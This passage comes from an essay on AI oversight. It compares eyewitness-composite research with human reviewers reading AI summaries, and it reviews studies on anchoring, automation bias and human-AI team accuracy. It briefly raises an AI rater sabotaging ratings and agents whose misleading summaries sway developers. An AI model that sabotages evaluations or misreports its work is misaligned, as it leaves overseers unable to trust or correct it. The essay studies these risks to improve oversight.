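Tredoux and colleagues looked for a fault and could only guess at two possibilities, both in the first experiment. Participants studied the face for three minutes, when 16 seconds was typical, and the lineup reused the same photographs. (According to Dumbell's 2008 thesis, *Face composite production effects on witness memory*, the lineup photographs were different.) Neither guess explains the second experiment, in which participants watched a film that showed the face for about 21 seconds and then saw a lineup of photographs. Those who built a composite picked the right person 18% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't.

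An unpublished replication of the first experiment is more damaging. In 2007 Maskow and colleagues copied it closely, including the three minutes of viewing, and found that 98% of builders and 100% of the others picked the right person. A collapse like the one Wells and colleagues reported would have been obvious whatever the baseline accuracy, so the procedure can't generally cause one. But the test was so easy that it could have missed a moderate loss of memory. Dumbell suspects that the innocent faces in Maskow's lineups were easier to tell apart from the target.

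The individual results give some reason for doubt on the other side. Seven of the other 21 comparisons used FACES, the program Wells and colleagues used. They came from Maskow, Dumbell, two experiments by Kempen, and a 2016 experiment by Sporer and others that averaged FACES with a newer program.

| Experiment | Correct picks: builders | Correct picks: built nothing | Wrong picks, target absent: builders | Wrong picks, target absent: built nothing |
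|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells, first | 10% | 84% | – | – |
| Wells, second | 18% | 60% | 26% | 20% |
| Maskow, three minutes | 98% | 100% | 5% | 8% |
| Maskow, 16 seconds (a) | 77% | 80% | 27% | 33% |
| Maskow, 16 seconds (b) | 83% | 93% | 37% | 53% |
| Kempen, 2009 | 44% | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| Kempen, 2012 | 69% | 83% | 3% | 11% |
| Dumbell, 2008 | 46% | 64% | – | – |
| Sporer, 2016 | 68% | 78% | – | – |

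Builders did worse in all nine comparisons. Even without the two Wells results, the remaining seven would all point in the same direction by chance less than 2% of the time. Pooling those seven, assuming each study split its participants evenly, gives an odds ratio of about 0.5 (range roughly 0.3 to 0.8). Builders did better in nine of the 14 comparisons that used other methods, so the overall figure of 1.01 could be an average of losses with one program and gains with others.

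This pattern also calls for caution, because it is easy to find one by sorting results after seeing them. Several of the seven comparisons came from the same university, so something other than the program might explain the pattern. Tredoux and colleagues did not test for differences between programs, because the variation left after removing the outliers was not significant. They acknowledge that a non-significant result doesn't rule out such differences.

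Leaving out the Wells results seems reasonable when estimating the usual effect. A reviewer of the meta-analysis called the size of their effects implausible, and Tredoux and colleagues think that may be right. But nobody has found out what went wrong, if anything did, and the estimate of 1.01 does not show that building a composite is harmless with every program.

### Caution or lost memory

In four of the five experiments outside Wells's that used target-absent lineups, builders picked fewer innocent people as well as fewer culprits (see the last two columns of the table). This suggests that building a face with FACES may have made them reluctant to pick anyone.

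Someone who spends twenty minutes trying to recreate a face, and never gets it to look right, may conclude that they don't remember it well and then pick nobody unless they are very sure. In 2004, Clare and Lewandowsky proposed a similar explanation for why describing a face in words can make people worse at picking it out. Dumbell recounts that this harm appeared when participants could answer that the face wasn't there, but disappeared when they had to choose someone.

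Dumbell uses an invented example to show how hard it is to separate caution from memory. Suppose police shine bright spotlights on everyone in a lineup. Correct picks fall from 50% to 30%, and picks of an innocent lookalike, when the culprit is absent, fall from 20% to 10%. Subtract the wrong picks from the right ones and witnesses have got worse, from 30 points to 20. Divide instead and they have got better, from 2.5 right picks for each wrong one to 3. On the signal detection formulas, d′ falls only from 0.84 to 0.76, while the criterion rises from 0.42 to 0.90. Almost all of the change is caution. (Dumbell warns that real recognition may not fit the bell curves behind those formulas.)

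The same problem affects research that seems to show a benefit. A 2001 meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham found that builders were 1.56 times as likely as non-builders to identify the target. Dumbell objects that the analysis counted only correct picks. In the two experiments with the clearest benefit, almost nobody picked an innocent person when the target was absent, so the experiments could reveal little about whether builders had simply become more willing to pick someone.

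Making people choose tests more directly whether builders have lost memory or only become more cautious. In Kempen's 2009 experiment, 21 builders and 10 people who had built nothing at first picked nobody. When they had to choose, 13 of the builders and 4 of the others chose the right person. Counting these forced choices, 74% of each group was right, which closed a gap of 21 percentage points. In the first Wells experiment, by contrast, forced choices raised builders' accuracy to only 30%. The two experiments used versions of the same program and similar procedures, yet Kempen's results suggest caution while Wells's suggest lost memory. Kempen's groups of 43 were also too small to rule out a modest loss.

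Better data would settle whether composites damage memory or only make people more cautious. An experiment could randomly assign people to target-present and target-absent lineups, record how confident they were, then make those who picked nobody choose someone, and plot correct picks against false ones at each level of confidence. If composites only made people cautious, builders and non-builders would fall on the same curve, with builders closer to the end where people rarely pick anyone. If composites damaged memory, the builders' curve would be lower.

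### A test with realistic delays

*Advances in Facial Composite Technology* (Pike, Brace and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the conditions of a police investigation. Its 245 participants watched one of four staged thefts, each one and a half to two minutes long. About two days later, some built a composite with a trained operator. Everyone saw a nine-person lineup 11 to 35 days after that.

One group used E-FIT, in which the witness describes the face and then adjusts it feature by feature. Another used EFIT-V, which shows a grid of nine whole faces. The witness picks the closest, the program generates nine more like it, and the process repeats until the witness is satisfied.

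Researchers had reasons to expect that the newer system, EFIT-V, would do either less harm or more. Wells and colleagues suspected that the damage came from breaking a face into parts, which people don't normally do, so working with whole faces should be safer. But EFIT-V also produces much more lifelike pictures, which might be easier to confuse with the real face.

| Group | Picked the right person, target present | Picked nobody, target absent |
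|---|---|---|
| E-FIT | 65% | 61% |
| EFIT-V | 73% | 65% |
| No composite | 61% | 58% |

If anything, builders did slightly better on both measures, though none of the differences was significant. Among people who picked someone, confidence remained a useful guide to accuracy. The correlation was .57 after EFIT-V, .37 after E-FIT and .44 without a composite, and the differences were not significant.

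Pike and colleagues then tested whether the effect was small enough to ignore and concluded that it was, but their threshold was generous. It was equivalent to a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between two equal groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a collapse like the one Wells and colleagues reported, but much weaker evidence against a loss of five or ten points. Pike and colleagues also mention another experiment that used FACES and found a large negative effect.

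People who knew the four thieves rated the composites' likeness 4.6 out of 10 on average, while the builders rated their own composites 7.0. The builders overrated their composites, but this did not seem to hurt their performance at the lineup, and people with poor composites did no worse than people with good ones.

The harm may depend on age. In *Holistic Facial Composite Construction and Subsequent Lineup Identification Accuracy*, Davis, Thorniley and colleagues (2015) found that building a facial composite made little difference to adults, who picked the right person from a lineup 35% of the time after building one and 32% of the time otherwise. Children aged 6 to 11 picked the right person 19% of the time after building one and 43% of the time otherwise. The meta-analysis includes only the adults.

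The evidence on building has a larger gap. Pike and colleagues chose the innocent people in their lineups because they matched descriptions of the thief, not because they looked like anyone's composite. Most of the target-absent results in the meta-analysis count all wrong picks together. The average of 0.93 therefore shows that builders don't pick innocent people more often overall, but not whether they are more likely to pick the one who resembles the composite. Kempen describes a 1987 experiment by Comish in which builders performed poorly when tested with faces that shared their composites' errors.

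### Viewing another witness's composite

Sporer and colleagues planned a meta-analysis of research on viewing but gave up because several of the ten experiments lacked the necessary figures.

*Viewing Composite Sketches* (Dekle, 2006) reports the main null result. Participants watched slides of a staged theft. The next day, some saw a composite made by a police detective, and a day later all participants took an identification test. One composite looked more like an innocent member of the lineup than like the thief, but seeing it had little effect. When the thief was in the lineup, 39% of people who had seen that composite were right, compared with 45% of people who had seen the other composite or none. When the thief was absent, half of each group correctly picked nobody.

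Each of these comparisons covers only about 60 people once those who answered "don't know" are left out, so a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Sporer and colleagues nevertheless describe the experiment as highly powered. Dekle also tested showups, in which the witness sees one person and says yes or no. In the showups, 42% were right after the misleading composite and 55.5% otherwise, a difference that was again not significant.

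Correct picks did not fall in either of the two experiments that Franzen and Sporer published in 1994, which supports the view that harm is rare. The results from the target-absent lineups do not clearly support that view, so the experiments are harder to classify.

| Target-absent lineups | Picked the lookalike | Picked someone else | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: accurate or no composite | 2% | 50% | 48% |
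| First experiment: misleading composite | 16% | 32% | 52% |
| Second experiment: accurate or no composite | 11.9% | 23.7% | 64.4% |
| Second experiment: misleading composite | 40% | 20% | 40% |

In the second experiment, the share of people who picked the lookalike more than tripled, from 7 out of 59 to 12 out of 30 (counts calculated from the percentages). These numbers are small, but caution can't explain the increase, because cautious witnesses would have picked nobody more often, and these witnesses did so less often. In the first experiment, the share who picked the lookalike rose from 2% to 16%. Anyone who had counted only wrong picks would have missed this harm, because the share of people who made any wrong pick fell slightly, from 52% to 48%.

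Mix-ups fell in only one target-absent comparison, Dekle's showups. Sporer and colleagues' figures for it add up to more than 100%, so it deserves little weight. Without that comparison, the average rate of mix-ups in target-absent tests rises from about 7% to 28%, instead of from 11.0% to 21.7%. This strengthens the evidence for contamination, but that evidence then comes from only two small experiments by one pair of researchers.

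### When viewing does harm

Sporer and colleagues give three conditions for harm: a brief look at the culprit, a composite seen shortly before the test, and a lineup of dissimilar faces. These conditions are not equally well supported.

Jenkins and Davies showed participants the thief for 50 seconds in their original experiment and for 140 seconds in a follow-up, and the misleading composite had a weaker effect after the longer view. The procedure was otherwise the same, though differences between the two sets of participants may also have contributed. They also found less harm when witnesses had recalled the face before seeing the composite. Both findings suggest that a firmer memory resists interference.

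In Franzen and Sporer's work, lineups of similar-looking people nearly halved mix-ups. Such lineups protect an innocent suspect more clearly than they protect the witness's memory. If everyone in the lineup looks a bit like the composite, a misled witness may still choose wrongly, but is more likely to choose a volunteer whom police know to be innocent.

Recent exposure is the condition with the weakest support. Viewers in the experiments by Wells and colleagues and by Kempen saw the composite two days before the lineup and still made fewer correct picks, though caution might explain that. The social media experiment by Elphick and colleagues, in which a lookalike's photographs did harm a week later, is harder to dismiss. A photograph of a real person may last longer in memory than a crude composite. If so, a lifelike AI-generated image of a suspect might too, and the harm would not depend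 on recent exposure.

A later review did not settle the matter. Vredeveldt and Tredoux (2022), in *Composite communication*, still treat contamination of other witnesses as a potential danger of publishing a composite. They conclude that police lack evidence-based guidance on whether and how to use composites.

### From witnesses to overseers

How well each finding might apply to AI oversight depends on whether it concerns building a likeness or viewing one. A builder works from their own memory and can reject a nose that looks wrong, while a viewer receives a likeness containing someone else's mistakes. In Goodyear, the witness who corrects the generated portrait is a builder, and another witness who sees it on the news is a viewer. An overseer who reads an AI's account is much more like a viewer, so the reassuring results on building apply poorly to them. Those results would apply better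 to a developer who read the log and wrote the summary.

The conditions for harm also have rough counterparts in oversight. Many developers have seen little or none of the agent's work, which is less than a brief look. They usually read the summary just before deciding whether to approve the result. And a developer looking for the cause of a bug may have several candidates, only one of which fits the AI's account, much as only one man in a badly chosen lineup fits the composite. If the conditions carry over, which no experiment on faces can show, ordinary review would often meet all three.

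Tredoux and colleagues think witnesses resist composites partly because they can see that something is wrong with them. A developer who never saw the agent at work may lack this safeguard, because they have no memory that a false summary would contradict, and fluent prose doesn't look rough the way an old composite does.

A more important advantage is that overseers can often go back to the original evidence. A witness's memory may be permanently damaged, but a developer who fully believed a misleading summary can still correct the mistake by finding a contradictory record in the log. This only works if overseers check the evidence, and Skitka's students often followed wrong instructions even with accurate instruments in front of them. It also works less well for accounts of a model's internal state, because people can't read activations unaided.

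Overseers also have more opportunity than witnesses to learn from experience. A witness may see only one composite in a lifetime, while an overseer may read hundreds of summaries from the same system and learn what it tends to get wrong, provided that somebody checks enough of them. But after many accurate summaries, the overseer might just as easily learn to stop checking.

Finally, accurate composites gave witnesses no measurable help, perhaps because they had already seen the face. But a developer can learn things from an accurate summary that would take hours to find in the log. So any harm that AI accounts do to overseers comes with a benefit that the eyewitness experiments barely show.

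## The case that AI assistance improves oversight on balance

Supporters of AI assistance argue that overseers can check little without it, and will be able to check less as AI systems take on harder work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose "amplified oversight", in which people and AI together supervise AI systems, even ones that outperform human experts. They worry that if human raters can't judge a system's answers, training will reward answers that only look good. They would still keep people involved, because AI raters have unexpected weak spots, human values change, and a capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings.

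On this view, an overseer should not ignore an AI's account just because it contains errors. Refusing all imperfect advice means also losing whatever it gets right. Being pulled towards the AI's answer is a problem only if it takes the overseer further from the truth, and simple statistics suggest that it often brings them closer.

### Averaging two estimates

Suppose an overseer and an AI each estimate how many records an agent has mishandled. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the errors of each have a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is

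(10² + 10²) / 4 = 50

so its standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. The average does better because the two errors sometimes fall on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel. If the true number is 50, estimates of 42 and 56 average to 49. The experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* found that people commonly underrate this benefit.

When one estimate is more accurate, it should count for more. Let σ_A be the standard deviation of the AI's errors and σ_H that of the overseer's. If the AI's estimate gets weight w and the overseer's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

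V = w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_H²

This is smallest where its derivative, 2wσ_A² − 2(1 − w)σ_H², equals zero, which gives

w = σ_H² / (σ_A² + σ_H²)

*Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. For an overseer who starts from their own estimate and moves towards the AI's, w is the ideal weight of advice. The table shows what it implies for an overseer whose errors have a standard deviation of 10.

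| AI's error | Best weight on the AI | Error at the best weight | Error of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

Even an AI whose typical error is twice the overseer's deserves some weight. But a simple average of their estimates is worse than the better estimate alone once one's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other's. To choose a good weight, the overseer needs to know roughly how accurate the AI is, which is hard to learn if they can't check its answers.

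### Shared errors

The gain shrinks if the overseer and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both trust the same misleading file. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the variance of the average is

(10² + 10² + 2 × 0.8 × 10 × 10) / 4 = 90

and its standard deviation is 9.5, barely better than 10. More opinions of the same sort add little. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of sources has a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of them is worth only 1.25 independent sources.

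Anchoring can create such a correlation even when the overseer has good evidence of their own. Suppose the AI and the overseer would each have an independent error of 10, but the overseer sees the AI's estimate and moves 80% of the way towards it. The overseer's new error is 0.8 times the AI's error plus 0.2 times their own, with a standard deviation of

10 × √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 8.2

That is still better than the overseer would have done alone. But if a manager treats the result as a second opinion and averages it with the AI's estimate, the AI's error has a weight of 0.9 in the average. The standard deviation of that average is about 9.1 instead of 7.1. Consulting the overseer has therefore reduced the standard deviation by 0.9, about a third of the 2.9 that was possible.

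Anchoring also makes the overseer less useful for detecting the AI's errors. If the AI's estimate is 20 too high, an independent overseer would be right on average, while an anchored one would be 16 too high. The anchored overseer would therefore differ from the AI by 4 on average instead of 20, so a manager who looks for disagreements will find fewer worth investigating.

Combining independent judgments from physicians and AI can improve medical diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a formula to combine diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases from five language models and from physicians who had not seen the models' answers. Four of the five models beat the average physician, yet adding one physician's diagnoses improved the results of every model. When a model missed the right diagnosis, an individual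 physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer than a model and a physician were. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now well out of date, so the size of the gain may have changed.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues tested combining separate human and AI judgments, and also showing people the AI's work. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the study treated their majority verdict as the truth.

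The AI fact-checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

In the first round, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without AI help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote.) The AI was right 87.7% of the time overall, but 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. The human majority was right on 71.3% of those sentences. Using the majority's verdict on them and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

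This gain of 1.6 percentage points came without anyone seeing the AI's work. It depended on the AI's confidence tracking its accuracy, and on people doing less badly than the AI on the sentences that were hard for it. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then gave nine groups different parts of the AI's output, while a tenth group worked unaided. Each group had about 72 people. The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences and separates those the AI judged correctly from those it got wrong. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the study's averages and regression results.

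| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | about 71% | about 64% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | about 69% | about 58% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 77% | about 53% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |
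| All of the above, with confidence | 84% | about 45% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when it was right and worst when it was wrong. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 61.5% to about 45%, so roughly one judgment in six changed from right to wrong. They over-relied on the AI even though the display warned them in several places that it might be mistaken. Showing only the overall verdict also seemed to lower accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not significantly.

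Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. They were the only form of assistance that significantly raised average accuracy on these sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. People who saw them had to reach their own verdict. The researchers classified each case by the AI's final verdict, not by the quality of the quotations, so people might have seen sound evidence even when the AI's verdict was wrong.

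Which display gives the best average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracies in the table also held for easier sentences, the display with reasoning and verdicts would beat search results and quotations whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right less often than that on the low-confidence sentences, but more often across the full set. On the full set, the display with reasoning and verdicts would therefore have the higher average accuracy, even though it left more of the AI's errors uncorrected.

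The researchers offered other groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. The bonus raised unaided people's accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. With the same bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided people. Every form of assistance also made people slower.

### Practice and the value of assistance

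In a further round, Jain and colleagues gave people search results and quotations for the low-confidence sentences, then took a majority vote. When they used those verdicts instead of the AI's, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when they used the unaided votes from the first round. This is their best result, and it supports the view that AI assistance improves oversight. But people who had taken part before could join the further round, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

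In a final set of experiments, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, which suggests that practice helped. The next table shows overall accuracy when different judges handled the low-confidence sentences and the AI handled the rest.

| Who judged the low-confidence sentences | Earlier rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Unaided majority | 89.3% | 90.3% |
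| Majority with search results and quotations | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Majority with the full output and confidence | – | 88.9% |

Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output with confidence now lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Sending those sentences to people still worked better than using the AI alone, whether or not they had assistance.

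These experiments therefore support combining separate judgments more strongly than they support showing people the AI's account. The participants were also non-specialists recruited online, and a single sentence is much easier to check than several hours of an agent's work. Assistance might matter more on tasks that an unaided person could hardly start, but the experiments didn't test any.

### The better of the two, or humans alone

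The best-known evidence against human–AI teams is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It makes two comparisons, and the conclusion about AI assistance depends on which one is relevant. It reports both results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

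| Human–AI teams compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Humans alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

People did clearly better with AI than without it. A g of 0.64 means the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it, assuming scores follow a bell curve. The negative result means that the better performer alone would, on average, have beaten the team. That comparison is demanding, partly because experimenters learn which performer was better only after the experiment.

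Teams beat both of their members when humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when it was the better one (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from experiments that used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

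The findings suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. People who could barely spot fake reviews had little basis for overruling the AI, and when they tried, they were less accurate than the AI alone. People overseeing a system more capable than they are are in much the same position.

Humans alone are the right comparison when a person has to make the decision, for example for legal or ethical reasons. But doing better than humans alone does not show that people can catch the AI's mistakes. Someone who copied every AI verdict on the hotel reviews would improve from 55% to 73% without catching a single mistake. The +0.64 result is therefore compatible with heavy over-reliance.

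The negative result from Vaccaro and colleagues doesn't show that oversight is useless. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight: taking over when an AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better with it than either the human or the AI could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for the third. An overseer who wrongly overruled ten harmless decisions but stopped one disaster would lower the team's accuracy and still be worth having.

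### Later evidence

Two years later, the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, with nearly all new studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They covered 420 papers and found much the same pattern, with g at +0.53 against humans alone and −0.35 against the better of human or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outliers changed it to −0.20. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability.

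Some of the poor results may reflect how researchers run the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went. When people received AI explanations without this feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, teams appeared to do better (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. No study had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern. If feedback does explain it, overseers will not get this benefit when nobody checks their approvals.

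Medicine offers a few of the most direct tests of AI assistance. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies comparing clinicians with and without language models. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way, and their combined result was too imprecise to show whether the models helped.

A newer trial found a large benefit and also counted how often the AI's advice misled doctors. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, difficult written cases. Those without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time. Those in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answers.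 Their final answers did so 57.5% of the time. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 uncorrected. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. By these counts, doctors ended up wrong far more often by disregarding good advice than by following bad advice.

The figure of 1 in 69 probably overstates how well the doctors resisted bad advice. About a quarter of the AI group's first answers were right, or roughly 69, so the count seems to include cases where GPT-5 was also right and the doctor had no reason to change. The AI group's first answers were also less accurate than those of the group without AI (25.4% against 37.2%). This could be chance, or the doctors may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Comparing the two groups' final answers avoids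 this problem and still shows a gain of about 20 percentage points.

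## How far people move towards an AI's answer when it is wrong

Even when an AI improves people's accuracy on average, it can lead some of them to change a right answer to a wrong one. In the trial with kidney specialists, this happened with only one initially correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues found it more often among pathologists.

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need a minimum share to work reliably (25% for direct DNA sequencing). If a pathologist puts a sample above the minimum when it is below, the test may miss a mutation and lead doctors to the wrong treatment. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

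The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage on 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The table gives the experts' average error in percentage points.

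| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The experts were significantly more accurate with the AI, although practice may have helped, since everyone used it in the second round.

Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 judgments with AI (7%), an expert switched from a right judgment to a wrong one after wrong advice. In 29 (5%), an expert switched from wrong to right after right advice. Harmful switches therefore outnumbered helpful ones, even though the average error fell. This can happen because the check counts only which side of 25% an estimate falls on, not how close it is to the true figure. If the true figure is 55%, moving from 90% to 60% doesn't count as a correction, because both estimates are above the threshold. A move from 24%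 to 26% when the true figure is 24% counts as an overturned judgment, although the estimate changed by only two points.

### How much weight the AI's estimate had

To measure the pull on the estimates themselves, Rosbach and colleagues used a regression, a formula that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = b₀ + b₁ × first estimate + b₂ × AI's estimate

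Rosbach and colleagues also allowed for some experts' habit of estimating high or low. The best fit gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate (b₁) and 0.44 to the AI's (b₂). If an expert's first estimates for two images were the same but the AI's differed by 10 points, the final estimates would differ by about 4.4 points. The researchers conclude that the experts were anchored, giving the AI nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts apparently had some sense of which advice was bad, but they still moved towards it.

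However, this regression would give the AI some weight even if the experts had ignored it. Someone whose first estimate was unusually far off will probably do better on a second look, and a better estimate will usually be closer to that of any reasonably accurate AI. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 30, and the experts' and the AI's errors are all independent with a standard deviation of 15. If the experts never looked at the AI's estimate, its weight would still be

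(1/15²) / (1/15² + 1/15² + 1/30²) = 4/9 ≈ 0.44

The exact match with the real result is a coincidence, because the inputs are illustrative. Independent errors are also an extreme assumption, since an expert who misjudges an image once will often misjudge it the same way again. The last column below shows the results if half of each first error recurs.

| Cases | AI's weight in the experiment | AI ignored, errors independent | AI ignored, half of each error recurs |
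|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The high weight on good advice is therefore weak evidence that the experts were following it. Selecting cases where the AI beat the expert also selects the worst first estimates, which experts would tend to improve on a second look anyway. The weight of 0.30 on bad advice is stronger evidence, because it is well above what either assumption produces. The experiment did not include a second round without AI, which would have shown how much of the movement the AI caused.

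The same gap affects the 38 overturned judgments, because an expert who first says 24% might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. It would help to count how often experts switched from right to wrong when the AI was right, since the AI's advice could not explain those switches.

### Which movements do harm

Weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two. It doesn't show whether moving was a mistake, so it can't measure harm by itself.

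Goddard, in a thesis on computer advice for doctors, considers the clearest measure of automation bias to be how often people change a correct answer after receiving wrong advice. Counting every error that follows wrong advice would include people who already had the same wrong answer. In four controlled trials in the thesis, clinicians made the wrong decision in 54% of cases with wrong advice (231 of 427) and in 42% without advice (172 of 407), so most of the errors would have happened anyway. When Goddard combined the trials, wrong advice raised the risk of error by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In absolute terms, that is about 12 extra errors per 100 decisions.

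Four other studies in the thesis counted overturned judgments directly and found rates of 6% (Friedman, 1999), 7% (Westbrook, 2005), 8% (Berner, 2003) and 11% (McKibbon, 2006). None had a control group for this result. Two of them tested clinicians who looked up information in electronic resources, which is rather different from receiving an AI's answer. The benefits could also be larger than the harm. In Westbrook's study, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%.

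Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within this range and take this as a sign that the effect is robust. But each rate depends on how often the system was wrong, and Goddard points out that such studies rarely reported this. If a system were hardly ever wrong, doctors would abandon few correct judgments because of it, even if they believed everything it produced.

A better denominator is the number of times that wrong advice met a correct first judgment. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use this measure, which they call relative self-reliance:

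relative self-reliance = correct judgments kept / (correct judgments kept + correct judgments overturned)

Their 46 participants, who were not medical specialists, diagnosed fictional patients with a cold, flu or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's advice. Half of the advice was wrong. With an AI trained on equal numbers of each disease, participants gave up 42% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. The pathologists' 7% is a share of all 560 cases, so their rate could be higher by this measure. If they received wrong advice after a correct first judgment in 100 of those cases, they abandoned that judgment 38% of the time. If they did so in 200 cases, the rate was 19%.

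Participants in the same experiment also used an AI that diagnosed dengue far too often. When they were right and this AI was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time. But when they were wrong and it was right, they accepted its advice only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the other AI. The bias was obvious, which seems to have led many of them to ignore the AI's advice. Even so, they gradually diagnosed dengue more often, including in answers they gave before seeing the AI's advice for that patient. This result was exploratory, but it suggests that someone who works with the same AI for long enough may no longer form a fully independent first judgment.

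### Ignoring advice or adopting it whole

The most useful earlier estimate of how far doctors move towards an algorithm's answer comes from *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), in which 157 British general practitioners read 20 patient descriptions and estimated each patient's risk of colorectal cancer. The doctors then saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, alongside their own and could revise their answer.

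On average, the doctors started 16.5 percentage points from the calculator's figure and moved 10.2 points towards it. The mean weight of advice was 0.54. This is clearer evidence that advice shifts people's answers towards it than the pathologists' regression is, because the doctors revised their answers immediately and moved away from the advice in only 9 of 3,140 responses.

Few individual responses were close to the average, though. Doctors ignored the advice in 29% of responses, adopted it completely in 27%, and moved about halfway towards it (a weight between 0.4 and 0.6) in only 12%. If every doctor moves halfway towards wrong advice, they all make a moderate error. If half adopt it and half ignore it, some patients get the full error and others get none. A second doctor would then catch the error more easily, because the two doctors would often disagree.

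Pálfi and colleagues found that doctors moved further, in percentage points, when the calculator disagreed with them more, although the increase tapered off slightly. Earlier research had suggested that people dismiss advice far from their own view. If doctors responded to a faulty calculator as they did to the real one, its largest errors would move them the most. The experiment can't confirm this, because it used only the real calculator's advice and did not measure harm.

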